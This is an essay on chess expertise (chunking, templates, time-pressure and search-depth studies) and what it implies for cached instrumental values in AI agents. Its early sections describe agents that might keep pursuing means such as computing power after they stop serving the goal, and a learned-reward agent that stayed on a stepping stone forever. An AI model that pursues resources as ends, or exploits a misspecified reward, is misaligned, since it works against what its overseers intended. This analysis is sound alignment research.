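# Chunking, intuition and automatic skill in human experts, and what they imply for cached values in AI agents

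## What it means to cache a skill or a value

Human experts often recognize what to do where beginners have to work it out. A chess master looks at a position and a good move comes to mind, while a novice goes through the possible moves one at a time. Psychologists have studied this difference in chess players, physicians, firefighters and many others. Some people who write about artificial intelligence infer from it that if human skill involves storing judgments, AI agents (programs that choose and carry out actions toward a goal over many steps) may also store more of them as they become more capable. An agent might store the judgment that a certain means, such as money or computing power, is worth having. The worry is that it could keep that judgment after the reason for it no longer applies.

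Whether the inference holds depends a good deal on what "storing a judgment" means, since the phrase covers several things. Chess makes them easier to distinguish because the rules set the goal, and everything else a player cares about is a way to reach that goal.

### Why a queen is worth nine pawns

Beginners learn that a queen is worth about nine pawns, a rook five, and a bishop or knight three. These values are not part of the rules of chess. A player wins by checkmate, an attack on the king that the king cannot escape, and in principle could choose every move by following each possible line of play to its end. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed why this is impractical in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10^120 lines. A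 machine that checked a million lines per second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

Shannon got around this by stopping the calculation early and scoring the position it had reached. The scoring formula gives each side 200 points for its king, 9 for a queen, 5 for each rook, 3 for each bishop or knight and 1 for each pawn, makes small adjustments for weak pawns and freedom of movement, and then subtracts Black's total from White's. The queen's 9 stands in for a calculation about winning that nobody can carry out. Shannon wrote that such values hold "other things being equal (!)" and apply only in quiet positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, for example, the count is meaningless because one side is only briefly a queen ahead.

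The queen's usual value of nine pawns can also be estimated from game results. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes a simple linear model that predicts who wins AlphaZero's games from the difference in piece counts alone. With a pawn set at 1, the fitted weights were 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen. The paper also covers chess variants whose rules change how freely the pieces move, and therefore what they are worth. The queen's value of nine thus reflects how games of ordinary chess tend to turn out, and a change of rules can make it wrong.

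A strong player will still give up the queen to force checkmate. In one old pattern, White moves the queen next to a cornered black king, on a square that a white knight protects. Black's rook has to capture the queen, which blocks the king's last way out, and the knight then gives checkmate. White has lost nine points by the piece count, but the points were only a guide to winning, and White can now see the win itself. Shannon expected a machine to manage this too. The formula values the king at 200, more than all the other pieces together, so a search that gets as far as the mate will score it higher than keeping the queen.

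### Caching, deliberation and amortization

The queen has *instrumental value* because it helps to bring about something else. Within the game, checkmate has *terminal value*, meaning that the player wants it for its own sake, though outside the game winning may be a means to prize money. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take, makes a closely related distinction between the *reward* of a situation, which is what it is worth in itself, and its *value*, which also includes the rewards expected to follow.

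*Caching* means storing the result of earlier computation or experience and reusing it instead of working it out again. The opposite is *deliberation*, working out what to do at the time of choice by considering options and their consequences. In chess, deliberation is mostly look-ahead search through moves and replies.

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) uses "caching" in a narrower sense, to mean storing a single number that sums up the long-run worth of an action or situation. Suppose a rat has learned that pressing a lever leads to food. The cached value of pressing contains no information about the food, so if the food stops being attractive, the value stays the same until new experience changes it. Psychologists use this fact to test for habits by outcome devaluation, in which they make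 the result worthless and watch whether the response continues. Look-ahead search predicts an action's worth from its expected consequences at the moment of choice, so it can adjust immediately. However, it takes more time and memory, and a long search creates more opportunities for error.

*Amortization* means doing computation during training so that a learned mapping can later produce good answers quickly. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024), a review, gives the example of the language model BLOOM, which took over a million GPU hours to train. The developers do this training once and hope that the model will be used enough to justify it.

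Amortization is a kind of caching, but it differs from keeping a table of answers. Shannon considered a table for chess, a "dictionary" giving the right move for every position, and dismissed it because there are roughly 10^43 positions. A learned mapping needs no entry for each case and will produce an answer even for a position nobody has seen, though the answer may be somewhat off. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), a paper about vision, calls this error the "amortization gap", meaning how much worse a one-step answer is than the best answer step-by-step inference could reach. It also treats one-step and step-by-step inference as ends of a continuum. Shannon's chess program falls in between, since it searches a few moves ahead and then uses stored numbers to evaluate the positions it reaches. Most human choices are probably mixed in the same way.

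### Perceptions, actions and values

At least three sorts of thing can go into a cache.

- A perception: what kind of position this is. Shannon noted that a master knows hundreds or perhaps thousands of standard situations, and that spotting a resemblance to one of them steers the master's calculation. Psychologists call a familiar group of pieces that memory holds as one unit a *chunk*.
- An action: what to do here. Masters play the first moves of a game largely from memory.
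- A value: how good this is to have. The nine points for a queen belong here.

AlphaZero's neural network has parts that correspond to these, at least loosely. A shared body of layers processes the board, a "policy head" turns the result into a probability for each move, and a "value head" turns it into an expected outcome of the game. When McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, examined the shared layers, they could read off many concepts that human players use, such as whether the opponent threatens mate. (Their method shows that the information is present. It can't show that the network uses it the way a person would.)

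In people, the three do not always occur together. A player may recognize the queen sacrifice pattern and still have to check that it works this time. A stored action may also exist without any stored value behind it. Many neuroscientists have modeled habits as cached values, but *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that this view is now in question and that newer accounts tie habits to sheer repetition. On such an account, someone who always turns left at a junction need not hold even an outdated judgment that left is better. Stored actions also typically fail in particular situations while working well overall. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) gives the example of trying to take a blocked path to the goal.

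Evidence that experts store a great many perceptions does not by itself show that they also store values. The inference to AI is about values, so it needs a further argument.

### More use, richer content, or persistence

"Experts rely more on the cache" is ambiguous too, and I think most of the confusion is likely to enter here.

Caching a skill may mean that experts make more of their decisions from stored judgments. In a fast game, a master plays most moves with hardly any calculation, while a beginner with unlimited time might calculate on every one. This describes how often a player uses stored judgments, but not what happens on the rare move where one is wrong.

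It may also mean that the cache holds more. A beginner counts every queen as nine points, whereas a better player's sense of a queen's worth already allows for whether it is trapped and how exposed the kings are. Something like this happened in AlphaZero when McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the output of its value head from human concepts during training. Material, or the piece count, began to matter at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. The weights on individual pieces settled near the conventional numbers after 128,000. Before seeing these measurements, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik compared games between versions from different points in training. He judged that the 32,000-step version tended to underestimate its successor's attacks and long-term sacrifices of material. The versions presumably also searched ahead during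 games, so stored judgment may not explain all of the difference in play. Still, a richer cache can make a player less rigid about material without any extra deliberation.

Caching may instead mean that stored judgments persist after they stop being useful, as when a chess player keeps the queen even though giving it up would win. Only persistence would make an instrumental value behave like a terminal one, because an agent that values something terminally pursues it whether or not it leads to anything else. An agent could consult its cache on every move and still drop a means as soon as it stopped being useful. Heavy use of the cache might make persistence more likely, since an agent that seldom deliberates has fewer chances to notice that something has changed. But that is a hypothesis, and evidence of heavy use doesn't establish it.

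An agent may keep valuing a means because it hasn't seen that giving it up would serve its end, or because the means has become an end in itself. Shannon expected a chess machine to sacrifice its queen for checkmate only if the whole combination fell within its computing limits. If the mate lies one move beyond them, the machine may keep its queen, and on that move it looks just like a player who values queens for their own sake. If it can search one move further, it gives the queen up, while a player for whom the queen had become an end would keep it even after seeing the mate. A *cached instrumental value* is a stored judgment that a means is worth having, which the agent uses without checking that the means still serves its end. It can therefore pass for a terminal value until something prompts the check.

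### How a trained agent could acquire them

The most ordinary way for an agent to cache a value is through reinforcement learning. The agent learns to assign a high estimated value to situations that regularly precede a reward, and then steers toward them. AlphaZero's value head came to weigh queens heavily because having an extra queen tends to precede winning, although no programmer had assigned the queen a value.

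Training can also compress deliberation into a direct answer. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), on training vision-language models to answer concisely, describes a short correct answer as "cached cognition". On this account, the computationally intensive thinking happened in training, and the choice of training data determines which thinking the model can skip. If an agent had repeatedly reasoned that more computing power would help with its task, this kind of training might plausibly preserve the conclusion and drop the reasoning.

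Cached values can also come from rewards that developers learn from human choices, which is more troubling. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Alice may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. Common methods of reward learning can't distinguish these motives, so they tend to assign reward to situations that people choose only for what they lead to.

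A small error of this kind can do a lot of damage, as their three-state example shows. An agent starts in a common state with zero reward and has a 1% chance per step of moving to a stepping stone, where the reward is -1 per step. From there it can reach a goal, which gives a reward of 100 and sends it back to the start. Following this loop as intended yields an average reward of about 0.97 per step. If the learned reward mistakenly assigns 5 to the stepping stone, the loop's average becomes about 1.03 per step, while staying on the stepping stone yields 5. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is -1 per step.

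Marklund and colleagues cite a real case from an earlier experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent playing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues' theorem about slight errors covers only the three-state example, and they expect trouble mainly where the real goal is hard to revisit and the stepping stone is easy to stay on. Unlike in the queen example, the ladder agent never had a stored judgment that outlived its purpose, because from the beginning the learned reward gave it as a goal what was a means for a human.

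### Shedding and deepening

Suppose an agent holds a cached instrumental value, such as the judgment that extra computing power is worth having, and then becomes more capable. *Shedding* the value would mean that the stored judgment stops influencing the agent's choices in situations where the means no longer serves its end. This could happen because the agent deliberates and overrides the judgment, or because the judgment becomes specific enough that it no longer applies in those situations. *Deepening* would mean that the judgment influences the agent's choices more strongly in the same situations. In the extreme case, the agent would pursue computing power even when it could see that having more would serve no further end.

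To tell which is happening, a researcher would compare how often weaker and stronger agents pursue the means when it no longer helps achieve the goal. Cases where it still helps can't distinguish the two, because a player who wants to win and a player who values queens for their own sake will both take a free queen. If the stronger agent pursued the means less often when it didn't help, that would count as shedding, even if it used the stored judgment in more of its decisions.

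## Memory experiments with chess players

Most of the evidence on how much chess players have stored comes from tests of their memory for chess positions. Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist who also played chess at international level, started this work around 1940. Knowing how much stronger and weaker players have stored helps when asking whether stronger players give up an outdated judgment more readily.

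### De Groot's grandmasters

Between 1938 and 1943 de Groot set up positions from tournament games that his subjects didn't know and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move as though the game were their own. The subjects ranged up to grandmasters and two world champions. The masters found better moves, as de Groot had expected, but contrary to his expectations they did not calculate further ahead (*Thought and Choice in Chess*, de Groot, 1978).

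For one position, he compared five grandmasters with five expert-class players, strong competitors ranked below master. A half-move in the table is a move by one side.

| Average per player | Grandmasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken to decide | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Longest line examined, in half-moves | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Moves mentioned in all | 35.0 | 30.8 |
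| Rated quality of the move chosen | 8.2 | 5.2 |

Four of the grandmasters would almost certainly have won the game from there. All five experts missed the chance, although they had looked about as far ahead as the grandmasters.

These averages come from ten people and a single position, and individuals varied a lot. Paul Keres and Alexander Alekhine, both grandmasters, mentioned no line longer than five half-moves, while one expert mentioned a line of ten. But Keres's report was conspicuously brief, and Alekhine did little more than summarize his thoughts, so both may have calculated more than they reported. The experts were also strong players, so the averages don't show how much a beginner deliberates.

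De Groot thought that experience lets a grandmaster see at once what a position is about and so concentrate on calculating the moves that matter. If that is right, the grandmaster's advantage should already appear in the first few seconds. In 1944 he tested this with four players: the former world champion Max Euwe; de Groot himself, who called himself a weak representative of the master class; a former champion of Utrecht, as the expert; and a weaker club player. Each saw a position for between 2 and 15 seconds, took about half a minute to organize what he remembered, and then reproduced it. Over 14 positions, Euwe and de Groot each earned 93% of the possible points, the Utrecht champion 68% and the club player 51%, even though the two weaker players saw some positions for slightly longer.

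The players' comments are at least as informative as their scores. After seeing a crowded position of 22 pieces for five seconds, Euwe placed all of them correctly. He described the black king and the pieces hemming it in as a single whole. He also inferred part of the position. He knew that the king had no free square, so something had to stand on the one square he couldn't account for, and he concluded that it was a knight. In the same five seconds he had noticed a possible move, which was the only winning move.

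In another trial, someone had put a black pawn where a bishop belonged. De Groot, who was the subject, spent some time looking for the missing bishop. He ruled out one square after another because a bishop there would have attacked or blocked something, and he would have noticed. He apparently remembered what the pieces could do to each other better than which pieces were on the board.

### Chase and Simon's three players

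De Groot wrote that masters perceive a position in "large complexes", but he had no objective way to tell where one complex stopped and the next began. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) looked for an objective way to find these boundaries by testing a master, a class A player (a good amateur) and a beginner.

In the memory task, each player looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it on an empty board. If the player made a mistake, they cleared the board, looked at the position for another five seconds and tried again. The middle-game positions came from real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. For comparison, Chase and Simon also scattered the pieces of real positions at random.

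On the first try at a position from a real middle game, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the class A player about 8 and the beginner about 4. With random positions, skill made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real ones. The master's advantage therefore depended on arrangements of the kind that occur in play, not on a better memory in general.

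Sixteen pieces is well short of the 23 or 24 out of 25 that de Groot's masters had managed. Chase and Simon suspected that their choice of positions was responsible, since several came from the middle of an exchange and the master complained of not getting the "sense" of these. They then tried nine calmer positions from master games. The master's score rose from 62% to 81%, the class A player's from 34% to 49% and the beginner's from 18% to 33%. The master recognized four of the nine positions from games he already knew, but scored only slightly higher on those (83%) than on the rest (79%).

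To find the chunks, Chase and Simon added a copying task, in which the player could look back at the original position as often as he liked. They videotaped both tasks and timed the gap before each piece. When a player put down several pieces after one glance, the gaps between them rarely exceeded two seconds. When he looked back between pieces, the gap averaged about three seconds. Chase and Simon therefore treated any gap longer than two seconds in the memory task as the start of a new chunk.

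A two-second rule would be arbitrary if only the timing changed at that point, so they also checked whether successive pieces were linked by attack, defense, adjacency, or a shared color or type. Only 3% of pairs placed within two seconds had none of these relations. After longer pauses the figure was 26%, close to the 32% for two pieces picked at random. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that the chunks are real and not a product of the two-second cutoff. Most of the master's chunks were stock arrangements such as pawn chains, castled kings and clusters of pieces of one color.

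Chase and Simon assumed that short-term memory holds about the same number of chunks in everybody, so they predicted that the master's chunks would be larger but no more numerous. In middle games his chunks were somewhat larger, averaging 2.5 pieces against 2.1 for the class A player and 1.9 for the beginner. But contrary to the prediction, he also recalled more of them, 7.7 per position against 5.7 and 5.3. He may have tied chunks together into some larger structure, or he may have filled gaps from general knowledge. De Groot had pointed out that a person could get more than 44% of the pieces right just by setting out a typical position from master games. Filling gaps this way would still draw on stored knowledge of chess, but it would not be memory of the board he had just seen.

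The 1973 results come from one player at each level. In *Expert Chess Memory* (1998), Gobet and Simon called that work "little more than an exploratory experiment", which is partly self-criticism, since Simon co-wrote both papers. They added that the master had been rather inactive in chess at the time and recalled much less than other masters do. The players also picked up real pieces, often several at once, so the number they could hold in one hand may have limited the measured size of a chunk.

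### How many chunks, and how a chunk suggests a move

Simon and Kevin Gilmartin used a computer program called MAPP to estimate how many chunks a master has. The program stores chunks in its long-term memory. When shown a position, it recognizes the chunks it knows, keeps a pointer to each in a short-term memory of limited size, and rebuilds the board from the pointers. With a modest stock of chunks, it recalled about as much as a class A player. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from this that a master's recall would require between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. Later writers often give the figure as 50,000.

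The estimate depends on the theory built into the program. The psychologist Dennis Holding argued that 2,500 chunks might be enough if a chunk records how pieces stand relative to one another and not which squares they occupy. A pawn formation would then need only one chunk, wherever it appeared on the board. To test this, Gobet and Simon flipped positions into mirror images or shifted them across the board, then asked players to recall them. Pertti Saariluoma ran similar experiments. Players did worse on the altered positions, which counts against Holding's proposal. Gobet and Simon took the result as support for the figure of 50,000, but it offers only limited support, because showing that location matters does not narrow the number of chunks to within a tenfold range.

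Chase and Simon also used chunks to explain how a master finds a good move. In their theory, a chunk works as the condition of a rule: if this pattern is on the board, consider that move. For example, a player who sees an open file might think of a rook move. The player then imagines making the move, recognizes patterns in the resulting position, considers the moves those bring to mind, and so on. Each step therefore combines caching with deliberation, because the player finds candidate moves by recognizing patterns and evaluates them by looking ahead.

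Some evidence for such rules comes from outside the memory experiments. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) cites Saariluoma's finding that players tend to choose a familiar checkmate even when a shorter but unusual one is available. A stored action would produce this choice, which is also a small example of how stored actions can go wrong.

### Templates and the CHREST program

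Chess players who do another task between seeing a position and rebuilding it forget very little, which conflicts with the original theory. The theory assumes that learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds, so a player who sees a board for five seconds has no time to store anything new in long-term memory. The player would have to hold everything in short-term memory, and the other task should make them forget most of it. Masters can also recall several boards shown one after another, which should be far too much for short-term memory.

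Fernand Gobet and Simon's answer was the template, a chunk that has come up so often in a player's practice that it has grown into a larger structure with a fixed core and open slots. *Five Seconds or Sixty?* gives an example that their program CHREST acquired. Its core fixes the squares of 13 pieces, seven white and six black, in a familiar kind of opening position. Its slots can hold further details of the particular game, and five are filled, including the white king's square and a white rook's. A template forms slowly, at the ordinary rate of learning, but filling a slot takes only about a quarter of a second, so a player who already has the template can record what is special about a position after a brief look.

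If this is right, masters should recall much bigger chunks than the 1973 master did. In *Expert Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon repeated the experiment on a computer, where players placed the pieces with a mouse, so hand size no longer mattered. They found the same two-second boundary, but the masters' chunks were far larger, with the largest averaging up to 17 pieces.

A further experiment varied how long the players saw each position, from one second to sixty. The 20 players included five masters, and the weakest group was again class A. After one second, the masters recalled about as much of a game position as the experts did after ten, and only slightly less than class A players did after thirty. The masters came close to their maximum recall after about three seconds. CHREST's recall followed the human data closely for both random and real positions. Gobet and Simon took the program's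 main time parameters from earlier work on verbal learning, which makes the match stronger evidence than if they had tuned the program freely. But they built the program with chess recall in mind, and the version that acquired the example template had 300,000 chunks, three times the top of Simon and Gilmartin's range.

Chase and Simon's chunks suggested moves. In template theory, a master's stored patterns can also point to plans and to a partial evaluation of the position, meaning a rough idea of who stands better. Masters would then store values as well as perceptions and actions, but the recall experiments can't test this because they only measure where players put the pieces.

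According to the Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power*, David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang argue that the masters' advantage comes partly from strategic knowledge, not only from familiar patterns. An expert may see that two positions are strategically alike even when their pieces form no common pattern, and this understanding may itself make the positions easier to remember.

### Random positions again

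Stronger chess players generally remember random positions slightly better than weaker players do, as Gobet and Simon found when they reviewed experiments that had used such positions with short viewing times. Many people had thought that masters lose their whole advantage when the pieces are scattered, because of Chase and Simon's result with random positions, one of the best-known findings in the study of expertise. But Chase and Simon tested only three players on a handful of random boards, so they could easily have missed a small difference.

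The chunking theory explains the lead fairly easily. When 25 pieces are scattered over a board, a few of them will form a familiar pair or trio by accident, and a player who knows more small patterns will spot more of these. The lead should also grow with viewing time, because a master can go on combining small chunks into bigger ones while a weaker player is still dealing with single pieces. Gobet and Simon found that it did grow in the experiment with viewing times of up to a minute.

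This small effect helps to separate rival accounts of expert memory. If masters remembered positions only through high-level descriptions, such as the opening that a position came from, their skill should not help them on a random board, which came from no opening. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch propose instead that an experienced player has a mental structure that mirrors the 64 squares and can quickly attach a piece to any of them. Gobet and Simon object that such a player should do very well on random boards, and masters don't. In *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, Gobet and Waters later had 36 players recall positions randomized in several ways, and skill again made a difference where the template theory predicted it.

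Chess might be a special case. Giovanni Sala and Gobet addressed this with a meta-analysis, *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, which statistically pooled separate studies from several fields. They found that experts' advantage in remembering random material from their own field is not limited to chess. This favors the view that experts in general have a large stock of small patterns. It doesn't rule out larger structures, which can't be detected with random material because it contains none.

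### Holding's objection

Holding's long critique of the chunking theory centered on the fact that chess players win games by choosing moves, which doesn't require rebuilding a board from memory. He pointed out that most of the chunks Chase and Simon found consisted largely of pawns, and pawn formations don't suggest many moves. The chunks also seemed too small to carry much information about a position. He thought recognition could at best suggest the first move from the position on the board, which wouldn't explain the looking ahead that follows. His own theory, SEEK (for search, evaluation and knowledge), attributes chess skill mainly to better search and better judgment of the positions the search reaches.

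Holding's most telling evidence comes from a 1982 experiment with Robert Reynolds. They showed random positions for a few seconds to players ranging from novices to experts. Stronger players recalled the positions no better than weaker ones, but they searched more effectively when asked to find the best move. If skill consisted of recognizing what is on the board, the stronger players should have lost their advantage in choosing moves as well as in recall.

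Gobet and Simon reply that Holding misread the theory, in which players recognize patterns in every position they consider during the search, not only the one on the board. A random position may contain almost nothing familiar, but a known pattern can appear after a few imagined moves, and a master is more likely to notice it. A memory test on the position on the board cannot detect this. They also think Holding underrates pawns, since players can judge from the pawn formation where the other pieces belong. For instance, a knight often does well in front of an isolated pawn.

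The reply removes the contradiction but makes the theory harder to refute. If recognition can occur at any depth of the search, nearly any success in a strange position is compatible with the theory, and a critic would have to show that strong players do better even in lines where no familiar pattern appears. Holding and Reynolds did not show this, and Gobet and Simon did not show that familiar patterns appeared in the lines the players searched, so the experiment does not settle whether the stronger players recognized more or calculated better.

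On other points, the two sides ended up closer than their tone suggests. Gobet and Simon accepted that the original theory had made chunks too small and storage in long-term memory too slow, and the template theory was partly a response to this. They also accepted that recognition gives only a first approximation, which is good enough for reasonable speed chess or for games against weaker opponents, and that professional play requires search. Their main complaint about SEEK is that it doesn't explain how a master decides what to search. Recognition is the only detailed explanation either side has offered for how a master picks out the few legal moves that deserve attention.

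Chase and Simon had made a stronger case for recognition in 1973, writing that players come to do by fast, unconscious perception what they once worked out by slow, conscious reasoning. Their experiment could not test this, because nobody in it had to choose a move. A master who plays the first move that comes to mind could get the same recall score as one who starts from that move and calculates for fifteen minutes. Euwe could rebuild most of a position after a few seconds, yet the grandmasters in de Groot's other experiment still took nearly ten minutes over a single move, and they mentioned slightly more possibilities than the experts did. A large store of patterns evidently doesn't have to replace deliberation. To find out how far it does, researchers have to watch players choose moves and see what happens when they have less time to think.

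## Experiments on thinking time and depth of search in games

In its simplest reading, chunking theory predicts that stronger players calculate less. De Groot's grandmasters looked about as far ahead as his experts, but he compared only ten players on one position. Later researchers either cut players' thinking time and measured how much worse they played, or tried to measure how far ahead they looked.

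Time pressure is a useful test of whether chess skill is mostly recognition or mostly look-ahead search, because recognition is fast and search is slow. A master can take in much of a position in five seconds but has to follow a line of play one move at a time. If skill is mostly recognition, strong players should play almost as well when they hurry, and their play should suffer less than that of weak players. If it is mostly search, hurrying should hurt strong players badly and shrink their advantage over weak ones.

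### Evidence that masters play well in a hurry

While he was world champion, Garry Kasparov played matches against national teams, facing four to eight opponents at once, which left him much less time per move than in a tournament. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, used the results to estimate his playing strength in these matches as an Elo rating. It was only slightly below his tournament rating, and they concluded that recognition matters more than planning at this level.

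Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* adds four more matches and gives Kasparov's median performance as 2682, which is still world class. But the middle half of the results spanned about 200 points. With so much variation and only one player, it is hard to say how much the lack of time weakened his play.

Roberta Calderwood, Gary Klein and Beth Crandall compared moves from normal games, at about 120 seconds per move, with moves from speed games, at about 5 seconds. According to the summary in *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023), masters kept up the quality of their moves in speed chess, but class B players, one level below class A, did not. A recognition theory predicts this result. However, two grandmasters rated the moves by eye, and their ratings did not distinguish masters from class B players in the normal games. A measure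 that misses such a large difference in skill could easily miss a decline in the masters' play too.

Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, used results from blitz tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' overall ratings, although blitz allows less than 5% of the normal time. Burns also expected time pressure to narrow the gaps between players, but less so among strong players, who could rely more on recognition, and his data supported this.

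### Why the blitz correlation doesn't rule out search

If blitz results account for 81% of the variation in ratings, the correlation between the two is 0.9. Players therefore finish in nearly the same order in fast and slow chess, but the correlation doesn't measure how much worse they all play in blitz. If every player lost exactly 300 points of strength in blitz, the correlation would be perfect even though they all played much worse. The players who recognize the most patterns may also be the best calculators, since years of practice probably improve both skills. Blitz results could then predict a player's rating even if slow games depended heavily on calculation.

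Blitz players can also calculate a little. Five minutes for 40 moves is 7.5 seconds a move, and players who have memorized the opening have more time per move in the middle of the game. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) disputes the assumption that they have no time to calculate, and reports that stronger players calculate more accurately.

Even a player who relied entirely on search might play only slightly worse with much less time. The number of possible lines multiplies with every half-move, so a large cut in time removes only a little depth. Someone who considered three possibilities at each step would see between one and two half-moves less far with a sixth of the usual time, and a little under three less far with a twentieth. A small drop in performance therefore doesn't show that the player was hardly searching. Predicting the drop for a player who relied on search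 would require knowing how much each extra half-move of depth improves play, and none of these studies measured that.

### What grandmasters lose

Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a chess program instead of human judges to measure how much worse players do when they hurry. They compared rapid games from six years of a grandmaster tournament in Monaco, played at an average of under 30 seconds a move, with slow games between the same players, played at about three minutes a move. They generally counted a move as a blunder if the program rated it at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best move.

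The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in slow games and 6.85 in rapid games. At 40 moves a game, that is about one blunder every five slow games and one every three and a half rapid games. The tournament also included blindfold games, in which players couldn't see the board, at roughly the rapid speed. They made 7.63 blunders per 1,000 moves in these, which was not reliably more than in ordinary rapid games.

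Chabris and Hearst called the difference between slow and rapid games substantial. Gobet replied that players made only 36.5% more blunders with less than a sixth of the thinking time, which could equally well support recognition. He argued that the increase should have been larger if search were the key. But lines branch, so cutting time sixfold doesn't mean cutting search depth sixfold, which weakens his argument. Gobet also pointed out that top players lose more games through an accumulation of small errors than through blunders, and that the program's count misses small errors. If small errors also become more common in fast games, the blunder count understates how much the players' performance suffered. He is right, though, that nobody can call the increase large or small without figures for weaker players or a theory that predicts its size.

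Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, tested whether strong players depend more on fast processes than weak players do. In games on an online chess server, differences in skill between players predicted results less well as time limits got shorter. They found the same in world championship matches. They concluded that slow processes matter at least as much to strong players as to weak ones.

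These findings are hard to explain with a pure recognition theory, and the championship matches make it harder to argue that the effect disappears among top players. But players in a hurry also run out of time or overlook things they would normally see at a glance, and these accidents make results less predictable even if the players lose nothing by calculating less. The findings are evidence against the claim that hurrying barely harms strong players' performance, but they don't show how much of the harm comes from reduced search.

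### First thoughts and final choices

In 2012, Jerad Moxley, Anders Ericsson, Neil Charness and Ralf Krampe gave players up to five minutes to think about a position, then compared the first move each player thought of with the move the player finally chose. Stronger players had better first ideas, but in complex positions both stronger and weaker players generally improved on their first idea by thinking longer. eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated* (2012) drew the lesson that people are better off thinking, contrary to popular books that recommend trusting intuition.

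According to Chassy and colleagues, the quality of the first move players mentioned explained 7.8% of the variation in their skill, while the quality of their final choice explained 15.2%. So strong players differed from weaker ones more after deliberation than before it. Chassy and colleagues object that the first move mentioned is a poor measure of intuition, because players usually spend a couple of minutes familiarizing themselves with the position before they mention any. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't help the case for intuition much, since deliberation may have improved those first moves.

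The kind of position may also affect how far players can trust their first idea. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition* (2022), players gave a quick choice, then other candidates, and then the move they thought best. Some positions were strategic and called for long-term plans, while others were tactical, meaning the outcome depended on the next few moves. The less skilled players had more trouble with the tactical positions, especially when rushed. Exact calculation tends to matter most in such positions, so time pressure should hurt players there, at least those who don't recognize the right move at once.

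Choosing a move mainly tests stored actions. Chassy and colleagues wanted to test stored values, which the recall experiments couldn't measure. They showed 63 players 56 positions from professional games for five seconds each. The players, who ranged from candidate masters to members of the world's top few dozen, judged who stood better in each position on a seven-point scale, from decisive advantage for Black to decisive advantage for White. The researchers compared these judgments with a chess program's.

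Skill explained 44% of the variation in the size of players' errors, even though all of the players were strong. This is good evidence that experts can judge what a position is worth almost at once. Their judgments were worse for positions with more pieces, as one would expect if players form an overall impression from smaller patterns. Players had no time limit, but most answered quickly, so long calculations are unlikely to explain the result, though a few short ones might have contributed. The players were judging whole positions, which is a much richer kind of stored value than "a queen is worth nine pawns".

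### How far ahead stronger players look

De Groot may have found little difference in search depth between players because his position didn't require much calculation, or because all his players were strong. Campitelli and Gobet (2004), in *Adaptive expert decision making*, therefore used complex positions. Stronger players looked further ahead, considered more positions and went through them faster. The figures for strong masters were sometimes ten times those in earlier studies. Campitelli and Gobet also gave players some problems with a limit of ten seconds, to compare extensive search with rapid choice. They concluded that players use either method depending on the task, and that earlier research had vastly underestimated how much experts can search. Their conclusion is more persuasive because Gobet had long argued for the importance of pattern recognition.

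In *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli repeated de Groot's think-aloud study with 22 players and two positions. Grandmasters and international masters, the rank just below, searched faster than experts and class A players, and both groups searched much faster than players in earlier studies. Connors and colleagues still thought the results supported de Groot's overall conclusions and fitted theories based on pattern recognition. Pattern recognition can itself speed up search, since a player who quickly recognizes each imagined position can examine more positions in the same time.

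### Planning depth in four-in-a-row

Chess is so complicated that it is hard to infer a player's depth of search from the moves alone. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, therefore used a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules are quick to learn, but the game has about 1.2 × 10^16 possible unfinished positions, so there is plenty of room to plan.

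The researchers built a computer model of how a person might choose a move. It gives a position a quick score by counting features such as pieces near the center, pairs that could grow into four, and threes that need only one more piece. Each feature has a weight, like the points for chess pieces. The model then searches by repeatedly extending the line of play that looks best for both sides and dropping moves that look much worse than the alternatives. After each step, it has a fixed chance of stopping. It also leaves out some features at random, as an inattentive person might, and adds some random error to its scores.

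The researchers adjusted the model's ten settings until its moves were as similar as possible to a particular person's. For example, someone who kept missing wins several moves ahead would tend to match a version that stops searching early. To calculate planning depth, they ran the fitted model on 5,482 positions from human games and averaged the length, in half-moves, of the line it rated best.

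Nobody observes this depth directly, so its meaning depends on whether the model resembles human thinking. The model predicted about 41% of players' moves in games not used to fit it. Its predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.35 with the actual times, and the squares it searched had a correlation of 0.54 with where players looked. People who watched short stretches of play could tell the model from humans only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

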